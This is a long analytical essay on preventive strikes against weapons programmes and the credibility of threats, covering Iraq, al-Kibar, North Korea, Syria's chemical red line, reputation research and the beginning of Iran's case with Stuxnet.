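A simplified version with invented numbers shows how common such mistakes could be. Suppose the second state loses 20 if it attacks, whether or not the first state is building a weapon, and loses 100 if it fails to stop one. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance of a secret programme is above 20/100, or 20%. Suppose also that the first state loses 10 by building and gains 50 if it builds and nobody attacks. Building is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack is below 80%. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy when the first builds 20% of the time and the second attacks 80% of the time.

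| | Second state attacks | Second state does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| First state builds | 16% | 4% |
| First state does not build | 64% | 16% |

In this example, four out of five attacks hit an innocent target. The share of attacks that are mistaken is 1 − w/S, where w is the loss from attacking and S is the loss from failing to stop the weapon. This share rises as w falls or S rises.

Inspections can prevent this even if they are far from perfect. Suppose that inspectors never raise false alarms, and that a state caught building loses 50 in the resulting attack. If the second state attacks only with proof, building is not worthwhile if inspectors would catch more than 40% of secret projects. The second state can then safely refrain from attacking.

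The main conditions for a mistaken attack are therefore fear of a large shift in power, a relatively easy war that would remove the threat, and poor information about what the target is building. Debs and Monteiro think Iraq met all of them. A nuclear weapon would have protected Saddam from an American invasion, while the 1991 war suggested that defeating him before he had one would be easy. The attacks of 11 September 2001 then made American leaders less confident that they could detect threats in time.

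Those attacks also made low-probability dangers seem intolerable. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly said the United States should treat even a 1% chance of a catastrophic threat as a certainty. In the simplified model, attacking over a 1% chance makes sense only if the weapon would do at least 100 times as much harm as the war.

### Objections to the model

Spaniel objects that poor information can't explain a war that began just as Iraq was opening up to inspectors. If uncertainty had been the problem, Washington should have used those weeks to negotiate. He adds that inspections, besides providing information, close off the easiest places to build a weapon, so building becomes more expensive and a promise not to build becomes more believable.

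Debs and Monteiro reply that Blix was much more ambiguous in his reports at the time than in his memoir. They also say that even if Washington had known in March 2003 that Iraq had no programme, it might have attacked for fear of missing a future one. The second reply preserves their model, but if a clean record could not protect Iraq because it might cheat later, then nothing it showed inspectors could have prevented the war, and the threat gave it no reason to cooperate.

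Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, objects more broadly that both governments caused their own failures of information by deluding themselves. He adds that standard bargaining theories ignore the cost of governing a country after defeating it. In the example above, if the cost of war rose from 20 to 80, the chance of a secret programme would have to be 80%, rather than 20%, to justify an attack. A government that underestimates the cost of an occupation will therefore attack on much weaker evidence than it should.

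How the agencies handled the aluminium tubes favours Lake's explanation. In the model, a government attacks knowing that it may well be wrong. Most American agencies instead told their leaders that the evidence of a nuclear revival was "compelling", even though the Department of Energy had already given good reasons to doubt it. The model helps explain why the war might have gone ahead even if the agencies had expressed more doubt, but it does not explain why they expressed so little.

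### Al-Kibar, 2007

Four years later, Israel showed Bush evidence of a real reactor. Syria was building it with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert, and had not declared it. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the air force could do so easily, but he wrote in his memoir, which Fuhrmann quotes, that attacking a sovereign country "with no warning or announced justification would create severe blowback".

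The evidence was also incomplete. The CIA was confident that the building was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because it had not found a plant for separating plutonium or any work on a warhead. Bush told Olmert that he could not justify an attack unless his intelligence agencies called it a weapons programme. After the intelligence failure over Iraq, he could hardly claim more than they did. He preferred to expose the reactor and demand that Syria dismantle it, keeping force in reserve.

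A public demand would have been a compellent threat, and Olmert did not want to make one. It would have given Syria time to strengthen its defences or start the reactor, and made it harder for President Bashar al-Assad to back down. Israel made no threat, and on 6 September 2007 its aircraft destroyed the reactor before it began operating.

Syria complained that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace, but it did not strike back. Israel kept quiet about the target and did not officially acknowledge the raid until 2018. This silence made it easier for Assad to do nothing. To justify retaliation, he would have had to explain what Israel had hit. Syria bulldozed the site and denied that it had been a reactor, but the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it very likely was one. Few governments condemned the raid.

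Israel was right about the reactor, and a reactor hidden in the Syrian desert was much stronger evidence of a weapons effort than Iraq's aluminium tubes had been. By asking for more proof, Bush reduced the risk of repeating the mistake of 2003. He also accepted a greater risk of leaving a real weapons programme alone, though he knew Israel might act without him.

Iraq responded to the 1981 strike with a large secret programme, but none has come to light in Syria since 2007. Syria had relied heavily on North Korea for the reactor, so it may have had less expertise of its own. Civil war broke out in 2011, and Islamic State fighters later seized the area around al-Kibar. Israeli officials have cited the seizure as vindication of the strike, although nobody could have foreseen it in 2007.

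## North Korea, 1993 to 2018

Syria did not retaliate after Israel destroyed its reactor, built with North Korean help, in 2007. In 1994 the United States had prepared to bomb North Korea's own reactor at Yongbyon. American officials had good evidence of a weapons programme and were confident they could destroy the site, but they held back mainly because they expected North Korea to attack South Korea in return. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006, and by late 2017 it had a missile that could probably reach anywhere on the American mainland.

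### What the inspectors found

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992. That May it told the IAEA that it had once separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel, a step called reprocessing. American intelligence had not known of any reprocessing, according to Sigal's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*. In July inspectors took smear samples from the boxes in which North Korean staff handled nuclear material. The samples pointed to three rounds of reprocessing, in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but North Korea had admitted to only one. The samples did not show how much plutonium North Korea had made.

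Inspectors could reconstruct the reactor's history from its radioactive waste or from the fuel still inside it. North Korea blocked both. It piled earth around a building at one suspected waste site, and American satellite images showed it burying pipes that led there. When the IAEA demanded access within a month, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1994 it unloaded the reactor and shuffled the fuel rods so that nobody could use them to reconstruct that history.

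American intelligence agencies thought North Korea more likely than not already had one or two weapons. The newly unloaded fuel held enough plutonium for five or six more, and Sigal reports that two larger reactors under construction would have produced enough for up to 30 a year. He argues that the IAEA, embarrassed by its failure in Iraq, worried too much about the missing plutonium and too little about this much larger future supply.

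### The plan to strike Yongbyon

In Frontline's *Ashton Carter*, a 2003 interview, the former assistant defence secretary says planners studied Yongbyon building by building and were sure that aircraft or cruise missiles could wreck the reactor and bury the plutonium without spreading radiation downwind. Carter expected this to set the programme back many years. The chief American negotiator, interviewed in Frontline's *Robert Gallucci*, was less hopeful. He says nobody thought force would end the programme, and that the aim would have been to hurt North Korea enough to bring it back to negotiations. The bombs would also have missed the plutonium dating from 1989 to 1991 because, as Carter testified in the Belfer Center's *Three Crises with North Korea*, no outsider knew where it was.

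The greater difficulty was how North Korea would respond. It had about a million soldiers near the border and thousands of artillery pieces aimed at Seoul. The Pentagon estimated that a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first three months (Pennington, 2017, *US foresaw a costly victory in war with NKorea in 1994*). Even if a strike had only a one-in-four chance (an invented figure) of starting such a war, the expected toll would have been about 135,000 military casualties, not counting civilians.

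North Korea could not hit the United States, so its protection from an American strike depended on how much Washington cared about South Korea. South Korea's defence minister told his American counterpart, William Perry, in April 1994 that another war would leave his country "totally wiped out", according to a cable that the National Security Archive (2014) published. An American strike would probably also have needed South Korean cooperation. When Israel struck Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, neither country could threaten comparable damage to a country that Israel needed.

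Ashton Carter thought the risk of a North Korean attack on the South was worth taking. He argued that Washington could have warned North Korea that such an attack would mean the end of its regime, then let Pyongyang decide how to respond. But he admitted that nobody could assure the president that North Korea was bluffing.

### June 1994

Perry later wrote, as quoted by Fuhrmann, that the United States was "prepared to risk a war" to stop the programme. In Frontline's *William Perry*, he makes the narrower claim that Washington was willing to risk a war but not to start one. He set the strike plan aside without rejecting it, and the administration sought United Nations sanctions first.

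Sanctions were dangerous too. North Korea said it would treat them as an act of war and threatened to turn Seoul into a "sea of flames". Gallucci's North Korean counterpart argued to him that United Nations sanctions would legally break the armistice that ended the Korean War, because the United Nations had fought in that war.

Perry wanted to send more troops before the sanctions began, because a stronger force would suffer fewer losses if the North invaded. But North Korean officers had watched the American build-up before the 1991 Gulf War and warned that they would not give the United States time to do the same in Korea, according to the National Security Archive (2013). Sending the troops could therefore have provoked a preemptive attack.

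On 16 June Perry was presenting President Bill Clinton with three options for reinforcement when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang. Carter had gone there on his own initiative, and North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, had offered to freeze the programme in return for talks and help with a different kind of reactor. Carter then announced the terms on CNN, which made them hard for Clinton to refuse. North Korea quickly agreed to a further demand from American officials that it not restart its reactor.

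The two governments signed the Agreed Framework in October. North Korea froze its plants at Yongbyon under inspection. An American-led group promised to build two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making bombs, and to supply fuel oil until they were ready. North Korea was to dismantle its own plants as the new reactors neared completion.

### Whether the threat produced the deal

Perry thinks one threat helped, although his government did not make it. Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, and Arnold Kanter, a former State Department official, called for a strike on Yongbyon in a Washington Post article. In a 2015 memoir, which Milan quotes in *Op-ed diplomacy*, Perry says the article focused minds in Pyongyang, where officials probably took Scowcroft to be speaking for the US government, and that North Korea then invited Jimmy Carter. But the article appeared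 on 15 June, the day Carter crossed into North Korea, so it cannot explain the invitation, though it could have affected what Kim offered.

Sigal gives the threats much less credit. He notes that North Korea offered in May and June 1992 to give up reprocessing in exchange for light-water reactors, and that Washington ignored the offer. Gallucci remembers the same trade coming up in talks in July 1993. On this view, three years of pressure failed, and the deal came once the United States negotiated over something North Korea had wanted all along.

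The earlier offers are good evidence that fear of an attack did not create North Korea's interest in a deal. They don't explain why it defied Washington over the fuel rods in May but accepted a freeze in June, as sanctions and reinforcements were approaching. The threat may well have affected the timing. But Carter's visit gave Kim a way to back down that same week, so the effect of the pressure can't be separated from that of the offer by looking at the sequence of events. Fear of war was also pushing Washington towards a compromise.

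Washington had warned North Korea that it would break off talks if the North unloaded the fuel without proper inspection. The North unloaded it anyway, and Washington broke off the talks. But North Korea never defied the more important demand, not to reprocess that fuel, so nobody learned whether Clinton would have bombed Yongbyon, and the strike can't count as a threat carried out or dropped. Perry said in 2017 that when his government vowed to stop a North Korean bomb, "then we really meant it", but in April 1994 he had assured the South Koreans that the United States would not initiate a war.

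The result is relevant to Delaney's third premise, that a threatened state will back down. North Korea halted its most advanced nuclear work for eight years without being attacked, though it received a lot in return.

### The collapse of the deal

The freeze held until late 2002. Ashton Carter estimates that without it North Korea would have had several tens of nuclear weapons by then, while Gallucci says more than 100. But both sides had grievances. Many in Congress regarded the agreement as appeasement, while North Korea sometimes received its fuel oil late and got less sanctions relief than it had hoped for.

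North Korea had also been cheating. In October 2002 it admitted to a secret uranium-enrichment programme, according to Frontline's *What is North Korea's nuclear capability?*, though it later denied having one. The United States stopped the fuel oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted its plutonium work.

American officials had to decide whether to keep a partial freeze with a government that cheated. The uranium programme was still far from producing a bomb, while the stored fuel rods could yield five or six within months. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, counts the end of the agreement as the first of at least six points where a different choice could have changed the outcome, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hinge Points*, a review of his book. The Bush administration saw further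 talks as a reward for cheating. When the journalist Don Oberdorfer brought back an offer from Kim Jong Il, Kim Il Sung's son and successor, to settle everything in return for a promise of non-aggression, a White House official replied that direct talks would reward "bad behavior", according to the Wilson Center.

Washington was preparing to invade Iraq at the time, which may have encouraged North Korea in two ways. President George W. Bush had called both countries part of an "axis of evil", and the Council of American Ambassadors' *Back to the Framework* suggests that many North Koreans assumed they would be next. The war also kept American leaders busy. On 3 March 2003, less than three weeks before the invasion, Ashton Carter worried that North Korea would "dash across the finish line" before Washington had a strategy.

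American governments had long called a nuclear-armed North Korea unacceptable. Wampler (2019), *The United States and the North Korea Nuclear Threat*, describes an internal memorandum from 1992 that used the word "intolerable". North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006 and the United States did not attack, so Pyongyang had some reason to doubt later warnings.

### "Fire and fury"

In 2017 North Korea was close to having a missile that could reach the American mainland, and President Donald Trump vowed to prevent it. On 8 August he warned that he would meet further North Korean threats with "fire and fury". Within hours North Korea announced that it was considering a plan to fire missiles into the sea near Guam, an American island with large military bases.

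By the end of November, North Korea had sent two missiles over Japan, tested its sixth and most powerful nuclear device, and launched a missile with a likely range of more than 13,000 kilometres, though it did not fire at Guam. The United States responded with tighter sanctions and military drills, including one with more than 200 aircraft. North Korea's foreign ministry said the only remaining question was when war would break out.

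Trump's advisers meanwhile debated a "bloody nose" strike, which the *Introduction for Hinge Points* describes as a limited preventive attack. Its aim would have been to frighten Kim Jong Un, who had succeeded his father in 2011, without starting a war. The idea relied on Kim being cautious enough not to retaliate, but a leader that cautious could probably have been deterred from using his weapons without a strike. Kim would also have had to recognise during the attack that it was limited.

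In *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn't go to war* (Los Angeles Times, 2017), Perry, who had drawn up the 1994 plan, opposed a strike. He expected North Korea to respond by attacking the South with conventional weapons. If North Korea then began to lose the war and its leaders expected to fall, he thought they might use nuclear weapons in desperation.

Both of Trump's threats count as not carried out. North Korea made new threats after he told it to stop, and it carried out the missile test he had promised to prevent. The first case is weaker evidence because his demand was so vague, but the second threat was clear. The two cases are weak evidence about his threats in general, since he later ordered attacks on Iran, which had no nuclear weapons.

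### The summits of 2018

Trump and Kim met in Singapore on 12 June 2018 and promised to work towards "complete denuclearization" of the Korean peninsula. Their joint statement had few specifics, and Wampler notes that American intelligence continued to detect North Korean work on weapons and missiles. A second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, ended without an agreement.

The threats may have frightened Kim into talking, or he may have felt safe enough to talk because he now had an arsenal that could deter the United States. The turn to diplomacy came a few weeks after the November missile test, which fits either explanation. His concessions favour the second. He suspended nuclear and long-range missile tests but kept his weapons, and a leader who expected an attack would probably have offered more.

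The arsenal has grown since then. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimates that by January 2026 North Korea had assembled perhaps 60 warheads and made enough material for at least 90. The number of assembled warheads had risen by 10 in a year and by 30 since 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). The missile tested in 2017 had the range to reach the whole American mainland. DW reports that North Korea showed and tested new missile systems in 2025.

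### How the option to strike closed

North Korea's means of retaliation increased over these years, while a strike could destroy less and less of what mattered.

| Time | What a strike could destroy | How North Korea could respond |
|---|---|---|
| June 1994 | The reactor and fuel for five or six bombs, but not the earlier plutonium | Shell Seoul and invade the South |
| 2003 | The plants at Yongbyon, but not plutonium that North Korea had already extracted and moved | The same |
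| After the 2006 test | The known plants, but probably not the hidden weapons | The same, perhaps with a few crude nuclear weapons |
| Late 2017 | Some of the plants, missiles and launchers | The same, with nuclear attacks on South Korea, Japan and possibly the United States |

Plutonium made the biggest difference to what a strike could achieve. Used fuel is heavy, highly radioactive and easy to find in a cooling pond, but the plutonium for a bomb is a few kilograms of metal that North Korea could hide almost anywhere. Once the country had extracted the plutonium, bombing Yongbyon could limit future production but could not disarm North Korea.

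American leaders became surer of the danger as their options got worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous programme would do 100 units of harm, and that a strike would prevent 80 of them but cause 40 of its own. Striking is then worthwhile if the chance that the programme is dangerous is above 50%, so leaders who put it at 40% will wait. Ten years later they are certain, but the target has hidden half of the programme's important parts and can retaliate harder. A strike would now cause 60 units of harm and prevent only 50, so it is not worthwhile even though the danger is certain.

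This is an argument for acting early, but Iraq in 2003 shows what can happen when a government acts on weak evidence for fear of acting too late. An earlier strike on North Korea would have destroyed more of the programme but still risked a terrible war, because North Korean artillery threatened Seoul before the country had any plutonium.

The United States could also wait without losing the option to strike. During the freeze, the fuel rods stayed at Yongbyon under inspection, where American aircraft could still have hit them. The freeze lasted eight years, longer than the four- or five-year delay that Robert Johnson had expected from bombing China's programme in 1964. The option closed quickly only after the freeze ended, when North Korea had strong reason to extract the plutonium before Washington finished with Iraq.

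## Syria's chemical weapons and the American red line, 2012 to 2018

Bashar al-Assad, whose reactor Israel had bombed in 2007, also had a large stock of chemical weapons. In August 2012, during Syria's civil war, President Barack Obama warned him not to use them. A year later Assad's forces killed more than a thousand people with sarin, a nerve agent. Obama prepared a strike and then called it off. Critics have since treated his warning as the standard example of an empty threat, although Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals within a year.

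### The red line and the Ghouta attack

Obama drew the red line on 20 August 2012 while answering a reporter's question. He said he would reconsider using force if he saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and he warned of "enormous consequences" (White House, 2012). He did not specify how much use would cross the line or what the consequences would be. *The Obama Doctrine* (Goldberg, 2016), based on long interviews with the president, reports that the defence secretary, Leon Panetta, did not know the statement was coming. Vice President Joe Biden had repeatedly advised against drawing such a line, for fear of having to enforce it.

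Assad at first used chemical weapons only in small amounts. In June 2013 the White House announced that Syria had done so several times (Rhodes, 2013, *Text of White House Statement on Chemical Weapons in Syria*). Obama responded by increasing aid to the rebels, which was a consequence, but not an enormous one.

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. The White House's *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government's Use of Chemical Weapons* estimated that the attack killed 1,429 people, including at least 426 children. The Syrian Network for Human Rights counts at least 1,144 deaths, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*.

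### The strike that Obama called off

By the end of August, five American destroyers were in the Mediterranean with cruise missiles ready, and France was preparing to join an attack. Secretary of State John Kerry expected it on 31 August. But on 29 August the House of Commons rejected the British government's motion on Syria by 285 votes to 272 (UK Parliament, *House of Commons debate on Syria*, 2013). The motion was cautious. It said a humanitarian response might "if necessary" require military action (SIPRI, 2013), and the government had promised a second vote before any British attack.

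The next evening Obama told his aides that he would ask Congress first. In a public statement on 31 August, which Small Wars Journal reprinted, he said he was prepared to order a strike and that it would work as well in a month as the next day.

Obama later gave Goldberg several reasons for not striking. United Nations inspectors were still in Syria, Britain had dropped out, and he believed a president's power to go to war alone was limited. The most important was that missiles could not eliminate the chemical weapons. Hitting the depots might have released poison gas, so the plan was to attack the military units that had used the weapons. Assad could then have survived the strike and boasted of defying the United States. The strike would have been what MIRI calls punishment rather than denial.

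A Senate committee voted 10 to 7 to approve the use of force, but the White House soon saw that Congress as a whole had little interest, and neither the full Senate nor the House voted on it.

### The removal of the declared weapons

On 9 September a reporter asked Kerry whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry replied that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but would not. Russia took up the idea the same day and Syria accepted it. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2013) called Kerry's proposal offhand and not seriously intended. But Obama told Goldberg that he had offered Vladimir Putin the same bargain at a summit the week before, which would make the proposal less of an accident.

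Kerry and his Russian counterpart, Sergey Lavrov, agreed terms on 14 September. Syria had refused to acknowledge that it had a chemical weapons programme. It now joined the treaty banning such weapons, which is enforced by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last 7.2% of these left the country on 23 June 2014, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission (2014), which ran the operation. The OPCW's head warned at the time that he could not say Syria had no chemical weapons left, CBS News reported.

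Syria kept its chlorine, which has ordinary industrial uses, and government forces used it as a weapon. The Century Foundation's *Red Line Redux* reports that a United Nations panel concluded the government was still using poison gas, though on a much smaller scale than before.

Assad had also hidden part of his arsenal. After rebels overthrew him in December 2024, the new government let inspectors into sites he had never declared. In May 2026 they found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, according to Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, UN News' *Syria* reports. The following month Syria added a production facility and two storage sites to its declaration, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Assad had declared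 26 locations and the OPCW suspects about 100 more, so nobody yet knows how much he kept.

### The strikes of 2017 and 2018

On 4 April 2017 a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people. In 2013 Donald Trump had publicly urged Obama not to attack Syria. Now president, he responded to the sarin attack three days later by firing 59 cruise missiles at the air base the aircraft had flown from. The United States warned Russian forces at the base beforehand, and Syrian aircraft were flying from it again within days.

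Chlorine attacks continued but brought no further strikes for a year. On 7 April 2018, an attack on Douma, near Damascus, killed about 40 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites linked to the chemical weapons programme.

Reported chemical attacks became much rarer after that. The strikes may have helped, but Assad had also retaken the Damascus suburbs and had less use for gas. When the United States accused Syria of another chlorine attack in May 2019, it responded with sanctions.

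### How to score the red line

| Threat and demand | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012: do not use chemical weapons, or face "enormous consequences" | Syria used them, and Obama sent the rebels more aid but did not strike | Backed down |
| September 2013: give up the arsenal, or face a strike | Syria gave up what it declared and hid some of the rest | Mostly successful |
| 2012 to 2018, whoever was president: large chemical attacks will bring force | The United States did not strike in 2013 but did in 2017 and 2018 | Late and partial follow-through |

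Officials and analysts disagree about whether the threat succeeded. Tim Kaine, a Democratic senator, told Goldberg that the threat was credible because Syria gave up its weapons. Derek Chollet, a former Obama official, called the result a "massive success". But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Syria Red Line, Three Years Later* (2016) said that Syria was still using chemical weapons, and Shadi Hamid of the Brookings Institution argued that Assad had escaped an attack while giving up very little.

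The follow-through rate depends just as heavily on how the case is scored. For the 2012 threat alone, it is zero. If Syria's compliance with the 2013 threat counts as adequate, that threat has no rate, because Syria didn't defy it. For the longer period, the rate is two out of three if only the attacks on Ghouta, Khan Shaykhun and Douma count. But Arab News reports that rights groups documented well over 200 chemical attacks during the war, and two strikes for that many attacks is a rate of less than 1%.

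The 2012 and 2013 threats are best treated separately. The first was deterrent, and Obama did not carry it out after Assad defied it. The second was compellent and achieved more disarmament than the planned strike could have, since the missiles would not have destroyed any of the stockpile. Trump's strikes show that the United States was willing to use force over chemical weapons, but they responded to different attacks more than three years later, so they do not count as Obama carrying out his first threat.

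The second threat worked even though Obama had hesitated in public and Congress looked likely to refuse to authorize a strike. If Assad gave up his stockpile because he feared a strike, he may have believed a threat that Obama would not have carried out. Russia may also have pressed him to give it up. Phil Gordon, Obama's former Middle East adviser, thought that Assad would have been even more likely to give up the stockpile after a strike, according to the Albright Stonebridge Group's *Senior Advisor Phil Gordon offers insights on U.S. policy*. Gordon also worried that other governments would doubt the next American threat.

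### Whether backing down weakens later threats

Gordon's worry goes back to the Cold War. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied deterrence, argued that a state that failed to respond to one challenge would invite others elsewhere. In the strong form of this view, backing down over Syria would make American promises in Asia less believable. Kerry used the argument on 30 August 2013, when he said other countries were watching to see whether Syria could "get away with it". Obama thought that bombing someone to prove a willingness to bomb was "just about the worst reason to use force".

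Daryl Press tested the idea in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) by examining how leaders privately assessed their opponents' threats. In 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept new arrangements for Berlin, then let the deadline pass. He renewed the ultimatum in 1961 and again did not enforce it. If reputation worked as Schelling thought, American officials should have taken him less seriously each time, but Press found that they took him more seriously as Soviet military power grew. He also found that German leaders in the 1930s judged Britain and France by their current strength and interests rather than by how often they had given way.

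Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, think that Press looked for the effects of reputation in the wrong place. A government that sees a rival back down may conclude that the rival cares little about the issue. In the next crisis, its officials will talk about the rival's weak interest without mentioning the earlier episode. The effects of reputation should therefore be clearest before a crisis, when states decide whom to challenge. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, for instance, its foreign minister reasoned from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not fight over a colony. Britain's reputation influenced Argentina's decision but was a bad guide to what Britain would do, since Britain did fight.

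Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested their argument on a dataset of 2,332 military incidents between 1816 and 2001. They gave a country a bad-reputation score of 1 in the year after it yielded in a dispute without using force, then lowered the score by 0.1 each year until it reached zero. They compared how often countries with higher and lower scores were challenged, allowing for military strength, distance, alliances, democracy and how many disputes each country had recently been in.

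| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not yielding for ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out challenges from the country it had yielded to | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, new challenge also over territory | More than 15 times as high |
| No military victory for ten years, compared with a victory last year | 50% higher |

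A change of leader did not reliably repair the damage. Yielding in a non-territorial dispute had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on later territorial challenges, so reputation seems to carry over best between similar disputes.

This is good evidence that past conduct matters, but it does not directly answer the question about threats. Yielding includes giving in to another country's demand, which is different from failing to carry out one's own threat. The study also measures whether other countries start disputes with the state that yielded, not whether they believe its next ultimatum. Finally, some weakness that the statistics do not capture could cause a country both to yield and to attract challengers.

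Researchers have also studied whether reputations belong to countries or to their leaders. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth ran two survey experiments, one about a conflict between the United States and China, and found large reputational effects for countries and moderate ones for leaders. Danielle Lupton's *Reputation for Resolve* (2020) combines experiments with case studies of how Khrushchev saw Eisenhower and Kennedy. She finds that leaders build their own reputations, especially through what they say and do early in office, and concludes that Khrushchev came to see Kennedy as less resolute than Eisenhower. A new president may escape some of a predecessor's reputation, though the survey experiments suggest that the country keeps much of it.

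Frank Harvey and John Mitton apply the idea to Syria in *Fighting for Credibility* (2016). They argue that Assad and Putin believed the 2013 threat because the United States had used force in Bosnia, Kosovo, Iraq and Libya. That would explain why Obama's hesitation did not immediately destroy the threat's credibility. Press's theory also explains this, because the destroyers were in place and a limited strike would have required little of the United States. The 2013 deal therefore does not show which explanation is right.

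Assad's later conduct doesn't prove that Obama's retreat emboldened him. He had used small amounts of chemical weapons before Ghouta, so he was already discounting the red line before Obama backed down. The sarin attack of April 2017 came five days after Trump's ambassador to the United Nations said that removing Assad was no longer an American priority. If Assad was judging American resolve at all, he probably gave more weight to that statement than to a previous president's decision in 2013.

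### The domestic price of backing down

A leader who fails to carry out a public threat may also suffer at home. James Fearon built a theory on this in 1994 and called the penalty an audience cost. Suppose fighting is worth −10 to a leader and quietly dropping the matter is worth 0, so the leader would rather not fight. If a public threat lowers the value of backing down to −15, fighting becomes the better choice. Such a threat is therefore a costly signal. Fearon concluded that democracies should find it easier to make believable threats, because voters can punish their leaders.

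Real audience costs are hard to observe, since leaders who expect a heavy penalty will avoid incurring it. Michael Tomz got around this in 2007 with a survey experiment on 1,127 American adults. They read about a country invading its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out, and 33% disapproved. In another the president threatened to intervene and then did not, and 49% disapproved. The empty threat raised disapproval by 16 percentage points. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger later showed that part of this penalty is for making the threat at all, which some voters dislike even if the president carries it out.

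Historians and political scientists who looked at actual crises found much less evidence of audience costs. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) argued that leaders usually keep their threats vague enough to allow a retreat, and that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier statement. Marc Trachtenberg (2012) examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs decided any of them. The experiments show that voters can punish an empty threat when everything else is equal, which is seldom the case in a real crisis.

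Syria fits the critics' account. Obama's wording was vague, and in September 2013 he tried to share responsibility for it. He said, "I didn't set a red line. The world set a red line," according to a transcript in Legal Insurrection's *Two Red Lines* (2013), a post on a conservative blog. Early that month, the Pew Research Center found that 63% of Americans opposed air strikes and 28% supported them. After the Russian proposal, 67% approved of his decision to delay an attack and try diplomacy. Carrying out the threat would probably have hurt him more with voters than dropping it did. The harshest criticism came from foreign policy specialists and allied governments.

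### The claim about Crimea

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine about six months after Obama called off the strike. According to The New York Sun's *Ukraine War Began With American Weakness on Syria*, Natan Sharansky, a former Soviet dissident and Israeli politician, is among those who see a direct connection. On this view, Putin saw Obama fail to act and concluded that he could take Crimea safely.

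The American Conservative's *Syria Hawks Were Completely Wrong About the 'Red Line' and Ukraine* reports that the journalist Julia Ioffe asked people in Moscow about the theory. A foreign ministry source told her the two events were unconnected, and Fyodor Lukyanov, an editor known for reflecting the Kremlin's views, called the link "absolutely made up". Such denials are weak evidence, because Russian officials had little reason to admit that their president had exploited American weakness, and they may not have known what he was thinking.

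Obama replied to Goldberg that Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, when George W. Bush was president and nobody thought him reluctant to use force. Bush had more than 100,000 troops committed in Iraq at the time, which may have made American help for Georgia less likely, but that is an argument about available power, not reputation. Obama also said that Putin acted in Ukraine because it was a client state slipping away from him. The timing supports this, since Russian troops took control of Crimea within days of Ukraine's pro-Russian president fleeing Kyiv on 21 and 22 February 2014.

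The statistics on reputation only weakly support the claim. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that reputation carried over poorly between territorial and non-territorial disputes, and Crimea was a territorial dispute while Syria was not. Russia also attacked Ukraine rather than the United States. Even if the 60% increase they found in challenges from onlookers applied in full and was entirely causal, it would account for only about 38% (0.6/1.6) of the challenges that followed a retreat, and the rest would have happened anyway.

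Records of Putin's discussions in February 2014 could provide much better evidence. The claim would be far stronger if his advisers had cited Syria when predicting a weak American response, and stronger still if earlier plans for Crimea had been shelved for fear of the United States and revived after August 2013. If the discussions covered only Russia's naval base in Crimea, the change of government in Kyiv and NATO's lack of any obligation to defend Ukraine, that would count against the claim, but not conclusively, because Syria might still have contributed to Putin's low estimate of American interest.

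## Iran's nuclear programme from covert sabotage to the strikes of June 2025

In September 2012, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew a red line for Iran, a month after Obama drew one for Syria. Iran was enriching uranium, which it said was for power stations and medical research, and Netanyahu wanted it to stop before it had enough for a bomb. Israel first bombed the enrichment plants in June 2025. By then Iran's enemies had already tried malware, assassination and explosives, so this case covers more of the MAIM escalation ladder than any other.

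### Stuxnet

Most experts attribute the Stuxnet malware to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted building it. Its likely target was Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. The malware could drive centrifuges at damaging speeds while hiding the problem from operators. *Restraining an Ally* (2018), a study of Israeli and American policy on Iran, reports that Washington took part in the operation partly because it feared Israel would otherwise bomb the plant.

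*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) infers from inspectors' records that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, about 12% of the 8,692 it had installed. Up to 10% of these centrifuges broke each year without sabotage, but this loss was unusually large and sudden. The Stuxnet malware is a reasonable explanation, though nobody outside Iran could confirm that Natanz used the exact equipment it attacked. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number" of centrifuges. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that his staff had caught the malware before it did any harm.

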